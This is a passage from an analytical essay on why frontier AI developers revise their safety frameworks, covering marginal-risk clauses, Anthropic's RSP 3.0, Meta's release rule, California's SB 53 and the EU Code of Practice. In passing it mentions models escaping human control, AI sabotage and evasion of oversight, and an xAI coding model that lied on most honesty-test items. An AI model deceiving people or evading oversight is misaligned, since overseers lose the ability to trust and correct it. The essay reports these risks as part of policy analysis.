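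Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. One principle in European transport regulation, for example, is that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Using a competitor as the baseline is much less common. They point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

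The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, has a clause that the first version, of December 2023, did not. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

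OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from another company's model, OpenAI achieves less by refusing the same request. In terms of the game, OpenAI uses the clause to announce that it will keep its safeguard unless a rival loosens its own. This could deter a rival that fears OpenAI will follow, or reassure a rival that OpenAI will not embarrass it by keeping the safeguard alone.

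Anthropic had broadened a similar clause in October 2024, and Google DeepMind added one in February 2025, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September 2025, but the new text still allows weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

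Three leading developers made their commitments more dependent on rivals within six months. The garbage can view does not predict that they would all move in the same direction. A shared worry about competitors explains this better, although the companies may also have copied one another.

### Why matching a rival can raise the total risk

To use such a clause properly, a developer has to know that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold. Williams and colleagues note that developers struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitively crossed the threshold for stronger protections. The developer also has to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker, but companies keep some safeguards secret, and others may not be visible in a model's behaviour. Competitive pressure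 tempts a developer to overestimate the rival's model and underestimate its safeguards, and either mistake can lead the developer to relax its own safeguards without good reason.

The developer must then show that relaxing its safeguards would barely change the total risk. For deliberate misuse, this is true only if criminals already know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A criminal may have heard only of the more famous model, for example, or may use each model for the part of the task it does best.

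The argument is even weaker for accidents. The harm from chatbots that sometimes encourage suicidal users grows with the number of people who use them. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with the same independent chance nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, to 1.99% (1 − 0.99²).

Small increases in risk also accumulate. If ten developers relax a safeguard in turn, and each raises the total risk by 5%, which it considers small, the total rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), though nobody decided to accept an increase that large. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that does not notice the water heating up. They also describe a faster version, in which one developer's defection leads the others to lower their safeguards at once.

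OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival slows this process but does not stop it. Suppose a rival blocks 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95%. OpenAI could drop to 70% if it judged that this would add little to total risk. If the rival then dropped to 40%, OpenAI could drop to 50% by the same reasoning.

Lowering safeguards can also expose a developer to legal liability. A developer that has recognised a risk and protected against it will find it hard to argue later that the risk was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare developers to asbestos mines that each expose the same worker to a dangerous dose. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold every mine liable, even though the worker would still have fallen ill if any one of the mines had been safe.

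All of this concerns what the clauses permit, and Williams and colleagues do not document a developer lowering its safeguards under one. Their strongest point, about verification, is that even a well-meaning developer rarely has the information about its rivals that these clauses assume.

### What Anthropic had promised

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is the best-known case of a developer citing competition when it loosened a rule. The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic would therefore have to stop training or deploying a model if those measures were inadequate for its abilities.

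Version 2.2 contained its own marginal risk clause, which Williams and colleagues reproduce, although critics often describe the commitment as a promise to stop regardless of what other developers did. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. The 2023 version had allowed something similar only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

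Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the old policy as committing the company to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description omits an exception in the old policy, whose promise to stop was strong but already depended partly on rivals. Version 3.0 therefore extended an existing idea more than it introduced a new one.

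### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans extended protections for itself but recommends that the industry go further, with each developer making a strong argument that expert-backed teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic says it will promote the recommendations, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

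The promise to delay remains in an appendix on competitors and applies in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument of the same kind. Anthropic will then delay until its overall protection at least matches theirs. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

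In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, the situation in which a developer in the game gets 1 for keeping a safeguard its rival has dropped. Anthropic does promise to be careful when every rival is careful, which is the sensible choice in a coordination problem. But it requires strong evidence that all of them are careful, a much higher standard than the one-in-two chance that was enough in the example. When it is uncertain, as it expects to be in many cases, it will use its judgement.

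The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* said the change meant that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The actual change is broader, because outside the two situations in the appendix, Anthropic has no duty to delay even if no competitor has released a comparable model.

Version 3.0 also added requirements for arguments based on marginal risk. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole poses a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, its risk report must compare their models and safeguards with its own. The report must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits Anthropic sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in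 the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These rules do not prevent Anthropic from continuing, but they make a decision to do so easier to criticise.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic attributed the change in its policy to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore revised its rule before a catastrophe had occurred and before the rule had forced it to pause.

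In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons that together made the old policy hard to sustain. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" in testing. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The second reason was an anti-regulatory political climate, and the third was that a single company could hardly meet the requirements at Anthropic's higher safety levels. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

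Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so that compliance was easy, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Admitting that it would not keep a promise was arguably more honest than quietly making the promise meaningless. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* makes a similar judgement, but also warns that other companies may use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

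Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026). He did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". CP24 reads him as saying that the company made the change more for safety than because of competition. But his safety argument depends on competition, since stopping would help nobody only if other companies carried on training models.

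CP24 reports that Anthropic's announcement presented the old policy as a threat to the company's ability to compete in a growing market. The announcement contains no such argument. Anthropic may have had commercial motives, but the argument it published is that pausing alone would make the world less safe.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0, gives a somewhat different account. He says he had pushed for the change since February 2025, mainly to fix flaws in the design. As he understood the higher safety levels, they would soon require Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed thieves, which it could do in time only by pausing, perhaps for years. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes his complaint that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare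 that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky does not believe the company gave in to that pressure.

Karnofsky also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity rather than a warning. In the game, such a company would get less than 2 when both developers keep the safeguard, so it would have no reason to want an agreement. If he is right, Anthropic could not have saved the arrangement by setting a good example. But he now works for Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge of its rivals.

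### Other readings of the revision

Anthropic could always have complied with its old commitment by stopping, so the commitment was unworkable only in the sense that complying might have meant a long pause while others continued. Two facts still support the planned learning view, which suggests that Anthropic may have revised the commitment simply because it was unworkable. The tests were ambiguous, which would be a problem even for a company with no competitors. Karnofsky also worked on the new text for a year, and a company reacting to a particular rival's launch would probably have moved faster.

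The appendix on competitors is the best evidence for choosing between these readings. Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a clear lead, though it would then face the same ambiguous tests and skilled thieves. The main difference is that no competitor could overtake it. This suggests competition explains the loss of the general promise, while planned learning better explains the new risk reports and published safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contained the appendix in July.

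A changed political climate is another possible cause. Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, when new AI rules seemed likely. By 2026, the US government was focused on competitiveness and growth. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were already well known when version 3.0 appeared. However, he began pushing for that version only a month after President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, so politics may have influenced when the work started.

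The political explanation of Anthropic's revision is compatible with the competition view, because politics affected the revision largely through competition. A law that required every developer to keep a safeguard would remove the advantage of loosening it. Without such a law, competitors remained free to go ahead, and Anthropic's promise became harder to keep.

The timing of version 3.0 looked suspicious because Anthropic published it on the day that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei to relax the company's limits on military use of its models by the end of the week. According to CP24, Anthropic risked losing a $200 million contract and being effectively blacklisted by the government. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* connected the two events in its headline, and Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* argued that the timing "can't be overlooked".

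The evidence that the dispute caused the revision is weak. Mint relays a CNN report in which a source familiar with the matter said the two were unrelated. Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols* reports that Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal the same. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Pentagon objected to limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and removing a promise to pause training would not have lifted those limits.

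Anthropic's conduct that week is better evidence of its motives than its denials are. Two days after version 3.0 took effect, Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's final demand (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reports that the Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. If Anthropic had revised its policy to please the Pentagon, it would probably not have refused the main demand days later. The ultimatum might still have affected the publication date, but these accounts don't show that it did.

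The dispute is also a problem for the competition view. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported on 15 February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift the limits that apply to ordinary users for their Pentagon work. Anthropic kept its limits on weapons and surveillance anyway, knowing the likely consequences. A developer can evidently refuse to loosen one rule under heavy pressure while it gives up another before the pressure has reached its full strength. Amodei may have seen the military limits as a matter of conscience and the promise to pause as a means to an end. The game treats both as payoffs, so it cannot predict which rule a company will refuse to give up.

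### The prediction that such policies would give way

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that "RSPs on their own can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". RSPs are responsible scaling policies, the general name for frameworks like Anthropic's. As Gallagher summarises their argument, building the most capable models costs billions of dollars, and the investors and computing companies that pay for them will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. Even a developer that starts out sincerely concerned about safety must therefore act like a profit maximiser to keep getting money and computing power.

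Hermle and Leicht made this prediction 19 months before version 3.0, and they were right that Anthropic would give up its most demanding promise when keeping it looked expensive. "Easily" was less accurate, given Karnofsky's year of effort, and so was "discarded", because Anthropic kept the policy and added new reporting duties. The published accounts do not show that investors asked for the change. Anthropic's own explanation is that a lone pause would make the world less safe, and that reasoning would lead to much the same revision without any pressure from investors.

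Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, thinks several developers have yielded to competition without revising their policies. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI released a model that it had classed as High in cybersecurity. Critics read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards that the release lacked, but OpenAI called the wording ambiguous.

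These cases support the idea that commercial pressure affects safety rules, but they make the competition view harder to test by looking only at revisions, because a developer that can reinterpret an inconvenient rule has less need to rewrite it. Anthropic's open revision may therefore be a sign that it took the wording of its policy more seriously than some competitors took theirs.

### The race to the top

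Amodei argues that competition can also make developers safer. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and benefits from it in the market, and its competitors then copy the practice. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

His main evidence comes from recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, he writes, and many joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

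Williams and colleagues describe some of the same rewards. A reputation for safety may attract customers, partners and talented staff, and protect a company if something goes wrong. A developer that acts early may also gain influence over later regulation.

In the game, large enough rewards of this kind can remove the coordination problem by making it better to keep the safeguard whatever the rival does. Suppose a developer that loosens alone still gets 2, but customers and recruits raise the payoff for keeping the safeguard alone from 1 to 2.5. A developer that keeps the safeguard then gets 3 rather than 2 if its rival keeps it too, and 2.5 rather than 2 if its rival loosens. Both developers therefore keep the safeguard without a law and without having to trust each other.

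Amodei's recruiting story is plausible, but he does not name the practices or the companies, or say how many of them changed their rules. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 contains claims that are easier to check. OpenAI published a broadly similar framework three months after Anthropic's first policy, and Google DeepMind did so after eight months. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's for requests about biological weapons. Anthropic says policies like its own helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. CP24 concluded from the announcement that the race to the top had not worked out, but Anthropic listed the spread of such frameworks among its successes. It was disappointed by the lack of agreement about the risks and by slow action from governments.

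Other companies copied documents and filters that they could adopt without great sacrifice. There is no comparable evidence that Anthropic's promise to pause led them to make a costly pause of their own. Engadget notes that the promise was a big part of Anthropic's pitch to businesses and consumers. If so, the company gave up something with commercial value, presumably because it expected to lose more by keeping it. A race to the top may therefore work for practices that are visible and require relatively little sacrifice, but fail for those that would make a developer lose its competitive position.

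Amodei admits that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real". He also sees a tension in his own strategy, because a leading company has more influence over its competitors, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Competition can thus explain both stricter and looser rules, so testing the view requires predicting which rules will do a developer more commercial harm than good. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. These decisions created one opportunity for such a test. If competitors follow at a real commercial loss, without being legally required to, the race to the top is stronger than the history of version 3.0 suggests.

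## The view that law and imitation drive revision

Anthropic's competitors copied its framework and its filters more readily than its promise to pause. Sociologists who study institutions would have expected this, because they argue that organisations rewrite their rules to match what regulators, peers and professionals consider proper. Organisations may do this even when the old rules have not failed and the new ones work no better.

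In "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that departments, job titles and written procedures often spread because people take them for granted as signs of a well-run organisation. Adopting them gives an organisation legitimacy, which helps it get money, staff and some protection from criticism. In one of their examples, a sick worker must see a doctor who follows accepted procedures, and whether the treatment works matters less. Looking well run matters most when results are hard to measure, as they are for a policy meant to prevent catastrophes.

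In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell named three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from laws and from organisations that others depend on. Under mimetic pressure, an organisation that is unsure what to do copies one that looks successful. Normative pressure comes from professionals who have had similar training and carry a shared idea of good practice from one employer to the next.

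DiMaggio and Powell expected the most copying where goals are ambiguous and methods poorly understood. These are also two of the three conditions of the garbage can model. Under that model, however, accidents of timing should leave developers with different policies, whereas the copying DiMaggio and Powell expected should make the policies more similar.

Meyer and Rowan also described decoupling, a gap between the formal rules an organisation displays and what it does. Suppose a builder's insurer requires a supervisor to inspect the scaffolding every morning and sign a form. The supervisor is busy, so on Monday he signs all five forms for the week. The builder has a rule and complete records, but nobody inspects the scaffolding after Monday. A year later the insurer starts requiring two signatures. The builder revises its policy within days, although no scaffold has fallen, but the only change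 in practice is that two people now sign the week's forms on Monday.

Nils Brunsson argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that a gap between what an organisation says and what it does can be useful. When an organisation faces conflicting demands, it may satisfy one group with its words and another with its actions. An AI developer might reassure regulators with its framework and please customers with its launches, without anyone there having planned to deceive.

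### The legal duties to revise

Two sets of rules put coercive pressure on the text of safety frameworks. The main duties under California's Senate Bill 53 are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The EU's duties are in the safety chapter of its Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
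|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Large developers of frontier models | Companies that sign the Code |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months after a model goes on the market |
| Earlier review | Each developer describes its own triggers | Required if the company has reasonable grounds to think its framework, or its adherence to it, is materially undermined |
| Explanation of changes | A justification for any material modification | A changelog for every update, covering how and why the text changed |
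| Deadline | Publication within 30 days | Unredacted access for the EU's AI Office within five business days |

Both sets of rules require developers to review their safety policies but not to revise them. A Californian developer must update its framework only "as appropriate", so it can review the text each year without changing it. The statute also leaves the term "material modification" undefined, as Zhu points out, so developers have some room to decide which edits need a justification.

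Three provisions of the EU Code can nonetheless lead a signatory to revise its framework when nothing has gone wrong there. A near miss involving a similar model elsewhere is grounds for an early review if it suggests that the signatory's own models pose unacceptable risks. The framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art", so a rival's improvement can oblige a signatory to improve its own. For the main risks, the framework's tiers (the Code's version of capability thresholds) must include at least one that the model has not reached, so a signatory with three tiers has to write a fourth once its model reaches the third.

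The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is legally binding. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* explains that EU regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act, so signing reduces legal uncertainty. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

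The wording of some revisions is good evidence that these rules had an effect. When Microsoft moved from discussing its framework every six months to at least every twelve, it wrote in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". Neither set of rules required the change, because both allow intervals of up to twelve months. Microsoft treated the legal minimum as normal practice and relaxed its own rule to match.

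xAI's framework of June 2026 is closer still to the legal text. In a passage that Zhu reproduces, xAI undertakes to determine whether "each identified systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable". Apart from a cross-reference, the Code has the same phrase. The passage replaced the numerical limit on lying that xAI had adopted in August 2025, so xAI gained the approved wording and lost a standard that outsiders could check.

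### The Seoul commitments and METR's catalogue

Companies were imitating one another before either set of rules existed. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and METR reports that four more joined later. The companies promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, although no regulator could fine them for missing the date.

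Seven of the twelve developers in Zhu's corpus published their first framework between 3 and 17 February 2025. One of them, Meta, wrote in the opening section of its framework that it was in line with the commitments the company had signed. In December 2025, METR still counted only twelve frameworks from the twenty signatories, so the pressure to publish had not worked on all of them.

METR supplied much of the professional standard. It introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and published its first catalogue of their common elements in August 2024. The December 2025 edition lists nine elements. All twelve frameworks it covers describe safeguards for released models, accountability arrangements and a process for updating the text, and eleven describe how the developer will protect model weights. Fewer set conditions for halting development or commit to drawing out a model's full abilities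 in testing.

Every developer has adopted elements that mainly describe an orderly process, while several lack the ones that could stop a project or make a model look more dangerous. This is roughly what Meyer and Rowan would predict. The protection of model weights fits their prediction less well, since good security is expensive and nearly every developer promises it. But developers have commercial reasons to protect their weights from theft, whatever their peers do.

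METR (2025) has also written an example framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on its own catalogue. The example contains sample language and blank sections, comes as an editable document, and is in the public domain, so anyone may copy it. METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code and is not necessarily what METR would consider a perfect framework. Two developers can publish the same clause because both copied it from a template like this, even if neither has read the other's policy.

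The three pressures are hard to separate because lawmakers copied the industry too. The Center for AI Safety notes that the Code formalises existing practices such as publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic made the same point about SB 53 when it endorsed the bill. The statute also requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". A practice can therefore start at one company, spread to others by imitation, and then become a legal duty for all of them. A developer that adopts the practice at that stage may do so because of the law, even though the practice came from a competitor.

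### Meta's 2026 revision

On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with a longer Advanced AI Scaling Framework. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta published the next day, calls the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". Zhu counts 81 material changes, 57 of them additions. No other revision in the study has more than 26.

The institutional account fits Meta's revision better than most, because a company that is catching up with its peers and with new laws will mostly add to its policy. Meta's first framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, according to METR's catalogue. By July 2026, Meta was also rating its models for loss of control. Naver and xAI already covered that danger, and SB 53 requires developers to address the risk that a model used internally will get round human oversight.

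However, Meta faced weaker legal pressure than most of its competitors. Weatherbed reported in *Meta snubs the EU's voluntary AI guidelines* that the company refused to sign the Code and warned that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The Code's duties to review and explain a framework therefore did not apply to it. SB 53 is a more plausible influence, but it had been in force for only three months, and the first yearly review was not yet due. The obvious way to estimate how many of Meta's 57 additions the law prompted would be to match them to the subjects in the statute, but nobody appears to have done this.

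In the most disputed change, Meta replaced its instruction for models it rates as high risk, "Do not release", with "Deploy with mitigations". If tests show that a model is high risk before Meta adds safeguards, Meta may now release it only with strong additional evidence that the safeguards withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Zhu classes the change as a weakening with some stricter elements, and notes that Meta states it openly in its changelog.

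The new rule resembles OpenAI's, so Meta may have imitated it, but Meta had also changed its business. It had been known for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download. A flat ban on release makes sense for such models because users can strip out the safeguards. Muse Spark, which Meta launched with the new framework, was its first proprietary frontier model. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI* reports that Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that running the model inside Meta's own products allows guardrails that would not exist once the weights were public.

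Mint's account contains two more possible causes. One is new leadership, which fits the garbage can view. Meta had hired Wang only in 2025, and he updated the framework while setting up a new AI division. The other is an alarming test result, which fits planned learning. Wang told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had "triggered some high-risk areas" early in training, particularly biological ones. Institutional pressure probably explains the many additions better than it explains the change to the release rule.

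Meta applied that rule three months later, when it released its next model in July. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model reached the high-risk threshold before safeguards were applied, but Meta concluded that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower. Under the old instruction, the company would at least have had to argue that the safeguards took the model out of the high-risk category. The rule's use in a real launch is evidence against the view that the revision was mainly for show, but it doesn't establish that the safeguards were good enough.

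### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by writing a second policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It published the framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major developer had yet published such a plan.

Anthropic's new document covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It also sets out how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic said it would use the document to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company believes best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

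If the compliance document is the framework that SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow, California can enforce promises in it but generally not promises that appear only in the voluntary policy. The law can also apply to the voluntary policy, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

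At least one set of commitments has moved from the voluntary policy to the compliance document. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for plans to audit the company's security. Anthropic expected these to include independent checks of its threat modelling, an audit of a sample of its controls, and periodic tests by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 left out the call for these plans. Zhu found the nearest equivalent in the compliance framework, where Anthropic says it has its security controls regularly tested and independently reviewed. The new commitment is more likely to be legally enforceable but is much less specific, and Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 does not connect it to the old one.

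Judging by the dates, Anthropic usually changed its voluntary policy first and its compliance document afterwards. It rewrote the voluntary policy in February 2026 and revised the risk tiers in the compliance document six days later. It changed the threshold for novel weapons in the voluntary policy on 26 May and in the compliance document on 8 June. In July, it changed the research threshold in the same order, sixteen days apart. If legal duties had driven these changes, the compliance document would more likely have changed first. The early risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which Anthropic introduced in March, do look like a response to regulation, because the EU Code requires every signatory to assess that risk.

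In the same document, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update. This goes slightly beyond SB 53, which requires a justification but no list of changes. However, Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so readers cannot check the changelog against the texts.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, included the compliance framework in a list of criticisms of Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Calvin called it a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy and said it had no binding provisions on internal deployment (a company's use of its own models). Amodei replied at length and, in Mowshowitz's summary, defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

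Amodei has a point, because a company that could be penalised for breaking any sentence of its policy would hesitate to try new commitments. But the gap Calvin objects to is serious. Developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else does, and the danger that AI will speed up AI research arises mainly from that internal use. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it assesses and manages such risks, but the developer can comply without ever promising to stop using a model.

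In May 2026, OpenAI also published a second document, a Frontier Governance Framework, alongside its Preparedness Framework. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI copied Anthropic's arrangement or its own lawyers reached the same solution to the same legal problem.

### How well the view fits the record

Institutional pressure explains when developers first published frameworks much better than it explains when they revised them. Seven of twelve first versions appeared within about a week of the Paris summit. Of the nineteen labelled revisions, four came within three weeks of that summit, the start of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, or SB 53 taking effect on 1 January 2026. Google DeepMind made one of them and xAI the other three.

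Four revisions in the windows is about what chance would produce. The nineteen revisions fall within 631 days, and the three windows together cover 129 of those days, or about 20%, so random dates would put roughly 3.9 revisions in a window (19 × 0.204). This test is crude because a yearly review duty would spread revisions through the calendar rather than bunch them, and because the count leaves out Anthropic's compliance framework, which the company plainly timed for SB 53. xAI's version of 30 December 2025 is also a convincing case by itself, because the company published it two days before the law took effect and renamed the document a frontier AI framework, the statute's term.

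Amazon is a counterexample. It signed the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, and its peers were revising their frameworks, but it had issued no new version by July 2026, seventeen months after its first. Anthropic issued seven in the same period. Pressures that both companies faced cannot explain that difference.

The view also does not easily explain the first safety framework. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, no law required one and no competitor had one to copy. METR had proposed the idea, and new regulation seemed likely, so Anthropic may have been responding to professional opinion or trying to influence the rules, but it was not conforming to an established practice. DiMaggio and Powell's theory allows for this, because they thought that the first organisations to adopt an innovation usually want to improve their performance, and that later ones increasingly want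 legitimacy. The origin of safety frameworks therefore needs another explanation, such as planned learning.

Policies with the same headings also differ greatly in content. METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere concentrate on risks in particular domains rather than on catastrophes alone. Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of the others. Companies also use different words for danger levels. Microsoft calls a model "critical" if it gives an expert meaningful help in developing a highly dangerous new biological threat, while OpenAI reserves that word for a model that enables the expert to do it.

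Similar headings over different contents are evidence of what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling only if developers' practice also falls short of their text, and outsiders can rarely observe practice. Without that condition, a follower of Meyer and Rowan could count both similarities and differences between frameworks as support for the theory. Some of the differences also have an ordinary explanation. For example, Cohere sells models mainly to businesses, so it is reasonable for its framework to deal with the harms its customers worry about.

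### Whether legal duties make policies more binding

Meyer and Rowan observed that organisations protect decoupling, the gap between their rules and their work, by avoiding inspection. The new laws make that harder. Anthropic, in its endorsement of SB 53, pointed out that developers would face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks, and that the bill protected whistleblowers who reported violations. The law also prohibits developers from making materially misleading claims about their own compliance. The EU Code requires a signatory's review to list every departure from its framework, with the reasons. In the scaffolding example, the builder would have to report that the supervisor signed the forms in advance, and a colleague could safely report it if the builder did not.

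Legally driven revisions can be more than paperwork. A developer that ignored its framework before 2026 risked embarrassment, but a revision can now change what a state may punish. Even routine compliance wording can therefore matter more than an ambitious voluntary promise.

Both sets of rules leave most of the content to the developer, and a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Microsoft's move to the legal minimum and xAI's replacement of a number with a general formula are consistent with this, although neither company has said that fear of liability was the cause. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that the law would ensure that companies' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it openly gave up its general promise to pause. That promise was in its voluntary policy, which SB 53's duty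 to comply probably did not cover. The law does more to keep companies telling the public about risks than to preserve any particular limit on taking them.

Legal duties could also reverse the usual form of decoupling. Suppose a developer tests its models every month. If its framework promises monthly tests, one late test is a violation, so its lawyers recommend promising quarterly tests instead. The engineers keep testing monthly. Anyone comparing the two versions of the framework would see a weaker commitment, although the company is as careful as before.

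## What can be inferred when nothing has gone wrong

A developer that has gone three years without a catastrophe could treat that record as a reason to relax its rules, a reason to keep them, or neither. On the planned learning view, a revision needs evidence, so whether the record justifies one depends on how much evidence it provides. On the other four views, an organisation can revise its rules without learning anything about the danger. If a period without a catastrophe provides very little evidence, an organisation that relaxes a rule because nothing has happened is not learning, even if it thinks it is.

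### The rule of three

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a simple statistical rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations without a death or complication. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, provided n is greater than 30. After 300 operations without a complication, a surgeon therefore cannot rule out a complication rate of 1%.

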